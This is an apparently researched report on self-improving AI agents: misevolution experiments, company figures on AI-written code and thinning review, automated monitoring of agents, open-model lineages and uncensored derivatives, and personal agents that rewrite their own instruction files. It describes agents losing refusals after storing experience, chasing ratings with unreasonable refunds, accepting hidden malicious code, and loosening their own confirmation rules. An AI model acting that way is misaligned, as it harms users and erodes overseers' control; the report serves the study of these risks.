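In one experiment, the researchers had a coding agent spend three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. The agent refused far less often, even though its weights hadn't changed. In another experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow (the sequence in which an agent calls its model) for routine programming problems. The last column shows the results when the researchers added a short safety instruction to the prompt.

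| Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After self-modification | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced the harmful result | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow wrote three answers to each request and combined them into one, favoring detail. This is a sensible way to solve programming problems, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The memory result is harder to explain. Some of the drop might come from filling the prompt with advice about getting code to work, regardless of the specific advice.

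Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for about fifty rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience favoured a bad shortcut. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never without the stored experience. The researchers designed those memories to mislead, so the 60% figure measures how much the models rely on memory, not how often real memories would mislead them.

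A tool that is safe for one task can be unsafe for another. One agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where the program left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used it without a necessary check.

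Agents were also poor at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and offered them to agents as possible tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. Adding one line of instructions to assess each project's safety first raised this to 69.0%, but the model still accepted almost a third. An agent that improves itself with published software therefore depends heavily on how well others have checked it.

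The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may better resist the decline in safety, but the decline has also appeared in other work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps as they stored experience from harmless tasks. Attacks on the agents became more successful early on, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In longer runs, safety continued to decline beyond 800 steps.

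Changes to a model's weights can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues tracked models that wrote their own coding problems and trained on them, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

A gradual decline in safety is easy to miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent follows its safety rules 1% less in each generation, the total loss after 50 generations is about 40%. This figure is a calculation, not a measurement, and it assumes that nothing corrects the drift. A test that compares each version only with its parent would find a difference of about 1% each time, too small to distinguish from chance in most of the experiments described here. Comparing each version with the original would reveal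 the decline much sooner.

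## What AI companies report about AI-written code and its review

In the experiments described so far, agents changed fairly small programs, and researchers could test each version. AI companies use agents on the software that trains and runs their commercial models. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from figures the companies choose to publish. These figures are high, but they measure different things, and outsiders can check very few of them.

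### What each company counts

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of code merged into production that the company can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the company's code, a term it leaves undefined |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
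| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Goal reached | A system able to act as an "automated research intern" |

Anthropic's figure for May has the clearest definition. Anthropic says its leaders had sometimes put the share at 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The May figure excludes these. It may be too low, because the company can't trace every line and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

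The September figure is from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on October 26. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that a "contribution" could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits, and that the prospectus doesn't specify how much of the code reaches production without human corrections. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what the company counts. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no outside party has verified several of its operating figures, and it has a commercial interest in them because it sells Claude Code.

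Output per engineer is just as hard to compare over time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the prospectus puts the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter. The first figure describes a typical engineer, while the second is an average, which a few people running very large numbers of agents could raise substantially. Output may also have grown more than fivefold in one quarter.

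The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose to 75% from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The survey's measure is much looser because it includes code that AI only assisted with, so the two percentages don't show how far Google is ahead of other companies.

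Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that the share of AI-written code is no longer a meaningful measure, because AI influences nearly every line. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports the figures he prefers. In the four weeks after Google's engineers began using a new coding agent, Argon, they submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks fell by about a third. If Pichai meant the number of rollbacks rather than their rate, the share of changes that engineers rolled back fell by almost half. That would be impressive, but four weeks is too short for some faults to appear, and other things may have changed at the same time.

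Anthropic's 26% comes from its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September. The company used its own models to rate work from internal records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat system, on a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and deploys it with no human involvement. In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. In February, less than 1% was at level 4.

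Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records could easily mislead a rater. If a researcher thinks about a problem for two weeks and then types a three-sentence instruction, the record contains only those three sentences and hours of work by Claude.

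Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still do only a small part of OpenAI's research. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

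### Lines, tasks and progress

The number of lines merged, the number of tasks led and the pace of research can change independently. Suppose an agent renames a function that appears in 2,000 places. It has written 2,000 lines, but the software does exactly what it did before. Now suppose a researcher changes one number in the training code, and the next model learns twice as fast from the same data. Or suppose an agent leads an experiment from start to finish and finds that a promising idea doesn't work. It has merged no code, but it may have saved the company a month of work.

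Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It raised this problem in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, and also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

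Other outside estimates are much lower. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.15. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they may soon be out of date because models have been improving quickly.

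Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes, though valuable, didn't save the company four years of work.

Studies of ordinary software companies also find that much of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and delivering a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Using data from 718 companies, Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) likewise found that gains in coding did not fully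 carry through to output. With AI agents, they traced the loss to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Less time for each change

Suppose a company's reviewers have a combined 200 hours a week to review 400 proposed changes, or 30 minutes per change. If agents increase the number of changes eightfold, to 3,200, the reviewers have less than four minutes for each. Spending half an hour on each change would then take 1,600 hours a week, which could use up much of the time the agents saved.

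The company could instead keep the half-hour reviews for the 400 riskiest changes and let software approve the other 2,800. Seven out of eight changes would then enter the shared version without anyone reading them, so the company would need to be good at identifying the risky ones. Anthropic's eightfold rise is in lines of code rather than changes, but the effect on reading time per line is the same.

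Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company tested its automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is a useful addition to human review, because the company's checks at the time had missed these bugs. But the test included only bugs that caused incidents, so it doesn't measure how many other bugs people catch that Claude would miss. The company would need to know this before it reduced human review.

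Anthropic's engineers wrote the code in that test, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. The experiments on programs that fail together suggest that a reviewer running on the same model as the writer may miss the same mistakes.

Human attention is also scarce while agents work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic found agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A company could shorten the wait by letting agents do more without asking, but then people would have less chance to stop a bad change early.

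Software does nearly all the monitoring of Anthropic's agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for more automated checks and sends about 50 to people. Since it flags one or two transcripts per thousand, the weekly total must be about 50 to 100 million, and people receive roughly one in every one to two million. That much human review could be enough if the software reliably picks out the worst cases, but the number of cases it flags doesn't show how many it misses.

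### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed outside evidence on review comes from a study of a software company that isn't an AI developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

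| | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

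Developers were proposing 2.09 times as many changes by the end, but AI wasn't responsible for all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the remaining gain came over the following months.

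The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the typical change was also longer. The company dealt with this mainly by shifting review to AI. People continued to approve about half of all changes without comment. They may have read some of these carefully, but they had less time to do so.

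When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. He et al. found no increase in the number of review rounds. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

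The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. At least one person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A small number of very active contributors may therefore account for most of the gap. Among the contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

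### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) stayed flat or fell slightly despite the thinner review. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would probably have reverted AI-written code much more often if it had often crashed the company's product.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The outdated permission check in the earlier self-editing experiments passed all its tests but let an agent keep opening a file it was no longer allowed to read. Nobody would revert a change like that until they discovered the problem, which could take months. Code that works but is needlessly complicated may never be reverted, even if it slows down everyone who edits it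 later.

The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays constant. Suppose one change in a thousand contains a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. If AI raises this to two in a thousand and the company makes 3.1 times as many changes, the number of hidden flaws rises more than sixfold, but the revert rate doesn't change. Less thorough human review could even lower the revert rate, because reviewers would notice fewer faults.

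Engineers might also be fixing bad changes instead of reverting them. He and colleagues found that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to submit a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. It is unclear from the data whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. To find out, researchers would need to link each fix to the change that caused the fault, and also track security problems and the time later edits take.

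### Agents on open-ended research

Even perfect code review would not show whether AI can do the research needed to decide what code to write. Anthropic's most striking results are on tasks with a fixed goal, such as speeding up training code. In its regular test of this task, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the size of these speedups depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the results don't predict savings in real training.

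In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

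In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for running experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were clearly rejected.

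The agents proposed directions similar to those the original authors had taken, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second test on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways.

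Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Still, the results fit well with Anthropic's. An agent working toward a score learns almost immediately whether an idea worked, while an agent doing open-ended research has to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

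Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model acted as judge and could see how the work turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can therefore often suggest a better step when a researcher has chosen poorly, but they don't yet match researchers at their best.

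### What the companies don't report

OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' safety and abilities doesn't mention this. When a company reports such work only in its publicity, outsiders can't tell what the model did, who checked it or how often similar attempts failed.

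*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) found that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code, but there is no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's index is a first step toward measuring how much research AI has automated, but it covers only one company and uses that company's own method. Measuring how much improvement comes from AI's ideas would give the best evidence of whether AI is improving itself. It is probably also the hardest of the three to measure, because a researcher and a model may pass an idea back and forth many times before either of them tests it.

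## Records of published models and open-source AI software

AI companies choose which figures about their own development to release. Outside those companies, much of the work leaves a public record, because people who alter open-weight models often upload the results to a shared website. The largest such website is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name, where anyone can publish or download models. It held more than three million public models by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article about the company's autumn report. Counting these models is easier than finding out which ones are related, what changed between them and whether anybody uses them.

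### How to reconstruct a lineage

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can label it with the model they started from and the kind of change they made. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these labels for all 1.86 million models then public on the site and used them to link each parent model to its derivatives.

Most derivatives are of three kinds. A fine-tune is a model that someone trained further on new data. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a program loads with the original ones. A quantized version stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Some derivatives are merges, which combine the weights of several models and so have more than one parent, but Laufer and colleagues found that these were much rarer.

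The family trees depend on uploaders naming each model's parent. If an uploader leaves the name out, as someone who wanted to hide the model's origin would, the derivative looks like a new model. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Laufer and colleagues also had to treat each size as a separate family, since each usually has its own page with no parent listed.

At the time of the study, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Thirteen quantized versions and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model. Sixteen of these eighteen had no recorded descendants. The other two, both fine-tunes, led to the remaining 128 models, and one had far more descendants than the other.

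Most of the family therefore depends on choices made in two fine-tunes. If the training data for the fine-tune with more descendants contained a fault, many of those descendants could have inherited it, but the thirteen quantized copies of IBM's original would not have. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may want to know about every change since IBM's version, but the label on each model lists only its immediate parent. Some other lineages on the site reach nearly 40 generations.

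### What changes from parent to derivative

Laufer and colleagues borrowed their method for studying inheritance from biology. They treated a model's labels as its genes and measured how much two models had in common. To do this, they turned each set of labels into a list of numbers, v, recording how often each term appeared and giving rare terms more weight. The similarity of two models is then:

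similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

This measure equals 1 if the lists have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if the models share no terms. Members of one family were much more similar than models picked at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were usually more similar to each other than to the parent.

Two derivatives of the same parent tend to have labels that match each other better than they match the parent's, because modifiers tend to make the same changes. For example, if a parent has a restrictive licence and lists ten languages, and two people independently publish English-only versions under a permissive licence, the two versions match each other better than they match the parent. If each person had instead changed a few labels at random, the versions would differ from each other by both sets of changes, but from the parent by only one. Some of the similarity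 may come from software that fills in the labels automatically. The labels also don't measure a model's behaviour, so two models with identical labels could respond quite differently to the same request.

#### Licences

A licence sets the terms on which people may use, change and share a model. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the licence changed in 15%. If the chance were the same at every step, a model five steps from the original would have a 56% chance of at least one licence change in its lineage.

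Licence changes mostly go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best order fitted 84% of the actual changes, while any order would fit about half of random changes. Licences with commercial terms or limits on use, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, were mostly near the beginning, and permissive licences and those that require derivatives to stay open were mostly near the end.

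Some of these changes seem to break the original terms. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit content. Yet derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which contains those rules. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of it, since an uploader may pick a familiar licence from the menu. Either way, the next person to modify the model sees permissive terms and may never learn about the original restrictions, which still apply.

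#### Languages

Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents. Laufer and colleagues measured the change, m, by comparing the parent's languages, P, with the derivative's, D:

m = 1 − (number of languages in both P and D) / (number in either P or D)

If a parent model lists English, French and Chinese and its derivative lists only English, m is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Derivatives drifted overwhelmingly towards English, which appears on more than 75% of the models that list any language. Chinese, the second most common, appears on 4.4%.

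Outsiders can adapt models for people whom the original developer neglected, and some do, but on average modified models are labelled with fewer languages than the models they are based on. A derivative may still understand languages that its uploader didn't list, and a model specialised for a small language would also count as narrower, so the labels are better evidence of which users modifiers have in mind than of what the models can do.

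#### Documentation

A model's main document is its model card, a page that explains what the model is for, how its makers trained and tested it, and what its risks are. About two-thirds of all the models had one. Within families, cards were almost always present, but a parent's card was roughly twice as long as its derivative's. The average drop from parent to derivative, about 5,000 characters, was more than the average length of a card on the site, 3,576 characters, probably because well-documented models have many derivatives and so are counted many times in the comparison.

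A short model card can be enough for a quantized copy, since it can refer readers to the original. But only the new card can record what the modifier changed, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Standard training software can write such a card by itself. The card may list the training settings correctly but leave out why someone made the model, what was in the data and whether anyone tested the result.

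### The derivatives of Qwen

The largest family on Hugging Face descends from Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's report on the first seven months of 2026, in a passage that the technology research firm Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives. That was 2.6 times the number based on all of Meta's models, and Google's models came second with 82,506. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. The company's reports give these totals:

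| When Hugging Face published or dated the count | Qwen derivatives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* |
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Constellation Research |
| November 2026 | Over 170,000 | 凤凰网 |

The first two rows give the same number, so at least one of them is inaccurate for its date. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have gained about 38,000 to 45,000 in the first seven months of 2026, so it would have begun the year with roughly 107,000 to 113,000. If it had already reached 113,000 in mid-2025, it would have gained almost none in the next six months, which is hard to believe for such a popular family. Hugging Face may have changed how it counts derivatives. The daily rate within one report is therefore more reliable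 than a growth rate calculated from two reports. The November total suggests that growth continued at a similar pace after July.

The whole site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models over those seven months, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 2,500 new models a day, so Qwen derivatives made up around 8% of them.

Most of these derivatives are adapters, which are small additions to a model. A table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, divides an earlier total of 134,553 into 94,320 adapters (70%), 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 quantized versions and 1,761 others. Adapters are popular because the person making one trains only the added weights, which takes much less computing power than training the whole model. The number of derivatives is a poor measure of how much research went into them, because each counts as one however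 much work it took.

Larger organisations also build on Qwen and other Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Many were converted to run on particular chips, especially Nvidia's and AMD's. So although thousands of people and organisations modify models, a few developers still make much of what they start with, and a fault in one base model could reach derivatives in many countries.

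People who modify models have a growing influence on what others run. The spring report from Hugging Face draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. Many of these developers quantize or adapt existing models and redistribute them. One community account, Unsloth, is now the third-largest source of models that others modify. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may well have a copy that passed through such an intermediary, and may trust it mainly because many other people downloaded it.

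### What repository counts miss

Few of the models on Hugging Face have many users. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In the spring report, only about half had fewer than 200 downloads. New uploads can't explain the difference, because even if every model added since then had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 60%. The two reports must have counted differently. Use is highly concentrated in both, and in the spring report the 200 most popular models received almost half of all downloads.

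Many of the unpopular repositories are failed experiments, student exercises or copies of one model in different formats. If someone fine-tunes a model and publishes it at six levels of precision, the site may gain seven derivatives from one piece of work. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because automated software tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times, and a company can download a model once and then serve it to a million customers.

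Hugging Face's counts also leave out private copies and models distributed on other sites, including Alibaba's own site, ModelScope, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Some of the difference may be real models missing from Hugging Face's count, and some may come from a looser definition, since Hugging Face itself found over 200,000 models when it included every one that mentioned Qwen in its labels.

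Private copies matter most for oversight. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records and a criminal group that fine-tunes it for its own use both have good reasons to keep the result private. Hugging Face shows only a download in either case, so its records can't distinguish the two.

### Derivatives with weaker safety behaviour

Some people alter models so that they refuse fewer requests, then publish them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj identified more than 8,000 Hugging Face repositories containing such models and tested twenty of the models on unsafe requests. The altered models complied with about 80% of the requests, compared with about 20% for unaltered ones.

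Eight thousand repositories are less than 1% of the site, and many are repackaged copies of the same altered model, so the number of separate modifications is smaller. The count could also be too low, since a search for models advertised as unrestricted misses those that aren't advertised that way. Even when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer may not be useful to somebody with harmful intentions, because a weak model may get the facts wrong.

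People make these models for different reasons. A novelist may want a model that will describe a murder, and a security researcher may need one that will discuss malicious code. The public record shows what they published but not how people then used it.

Safety can also decline without anyone intending it. In the misevolution experiments, models became less safe after training on coding problems they had written themselves, with no harmful material involved. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about a derivative. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a developer's test, that result applies only to the weights tested, usually with one particular prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so someone has to run the test again.

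The kind of change gives a rough idea of how well a result from the original model applies to a modified one. The result is probably a fair guide to a carefully quantized copy, which is meant to behave like the original. It is a worse guide to a fine-tune, and worse still after several generations of fine-tuning by different people. Even a harmless adapter that teaches a model to write in a certain style may change how it responds to unrelated requests.

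Repeating a safety test on every derivative would take a lot of machine time, but it is possible. Testing the 151,448 Qwen derivatives at one hour each would take about 17 years on one machine, or a little over a month on 200. It makes more sense to start with the most popular models, the roughly 44,000 (1.5% of repositories) that account for nearly all downloads. Testing these would protect ordinary users fairly well, though it would miss a dangerous model that only a few people want.

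### Agents as publishers and contributors

凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent. The site gained around two million repositories in the first ten months of the year, including models, datasets and small applications. If September was an average month, agents created nearly 30,000 repositories that month. The number of applications they created rose from about 3,000 in April to 6,500 in September.

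Agents that don't identify themselves are missing from these figures. An agent that uploads a file may only be following a person's instruction, so the figures show who carried out the upload but not who decided what to publish.

Agents also propose changes to software that other people maintain. Much of the world's open-source code, including the libraries that AI developers use to train and run models, is on GitHub, a website for storing programs and discussing changes to them. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (2025), Li, Zhang and Hassan collected over 456,000 changes proposed by five coding agents in about 61,000 repositories. The agents worked faster than people, but maintainers accepted their proposals less often, and their changes tended to be simpler. One developer used an agent to submit as many proposals in three days as they had in the previous three years.

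In a smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 proposals that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them. Just over half of the merged proposals, or about 46% of the total, went in without further edits. Developers most often used Claude Code to reorganise code, write tests or improve documentation.

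These acceptance rates are high partly because a person oversaw each proposal and could discard bad ones before anyone else saw them. Some of those people were probably regular contributors whom the maintainers already trusted. The rates would likely be lower for an agent that searches GitHub on its own for things to fix. Both studies date from 2025, and better models have since appeared, so current rates may be higher. Neither study measures how the changes affected the speed of AI development.

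The number of proposals can matter more to a maintainer than the share that are good. Reviewing time is as scarce in open-source projects as it is inside companies, so even good changes may have to wait. A company can hire reviewers or change what it asks of its staff, but a volunteer project can do neither, and a stranger with an AI agent can submit more proposals with almost no effort.

Projects have responded with quite different rules:

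| Project | Rule on AI contributions | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Forbids contributions made with AI language tools | 2024 |
| QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another | Declines code that its maintainers believe contains AI-generated content | 2025 |
| llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on ordinary computers | Allows AI as an aid but rejects changes that are mostly AI-written | By early 2026 |
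| LLVM, a set of tools for building programs | Allows AI-written code if a person has read it and can answer questions about it | 2026 |

QEMU's rule exists mainly for legal reasons. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and it isn't clear how anyone can certify that for a model's output. LLVM's rule is more about saving maintainers' time. It requires contributors to do the first review themselves, which seems fairer because they chose to use an agent.

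All these rules depend heavily on contributors' honesty. Maintainers have no reliable way to tell whether a model wrote a well-made forty-line change, so a ban on AI-written code mostly stops contributors who would have disclosed that they used a model. A requirement that contributors understand their code is somewhat easier to enforce because reviewers can ask them about it, although contributors can have an AI agent write the answers.

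### Personal agents that edit their own instructions

Changes to a personal agent can happen without being proposed to anyone. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025 under another name. The user connects a language model of their choice and sends requests through an ordinary messaging service, and OpenClaw can read files, run commands and operate online accounts.

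Much of OpenClaw's behaviour depends on plain text files in a folder on that computer. One describes the agent's character and the limits it should respect, while others hold working instructions and memories. The agent can edit these files, which changes its prompts, p, and its memory, m, but not the model's weights, θ. If a user complains about constant requests for confirmation, the agent might write itself a rule to ask less often, and the rule would also apply to later tasks that the user didn't have in mind. The edit takes effect when the agent next reads the file, without having to pass a validation gate like those in the permission experiments.

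Users can also install "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, for jobs such as managing a calendar. People share them through a public collection called ClawHub. A skill adds to the agent's tools, T, and its text becomes part of what the model reads, so a check for malicious code could miss a harmful sentence in plain English. The agent may not reliably judge what is safe to install, since the models in the misevolution experiments rarely refused open-source projects with malicious code hidden in them.

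After a few months of use, two people who installed the same version of OpenClaw may have agents that behave quite differently, because each agent has its own memories, rewritten instructions and mix of other people's skills. Steinberger's repository records changes to the shared program, and ClawHub lists published skills, but each agent's combination of these exists only on its user's computer. If such an agent does something harmful, its owner may be the only person who can find out which changes contributed, provided that the agent hasn't since rewritten the files.

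## Incidents in which code changes or AI agents escaped supervision

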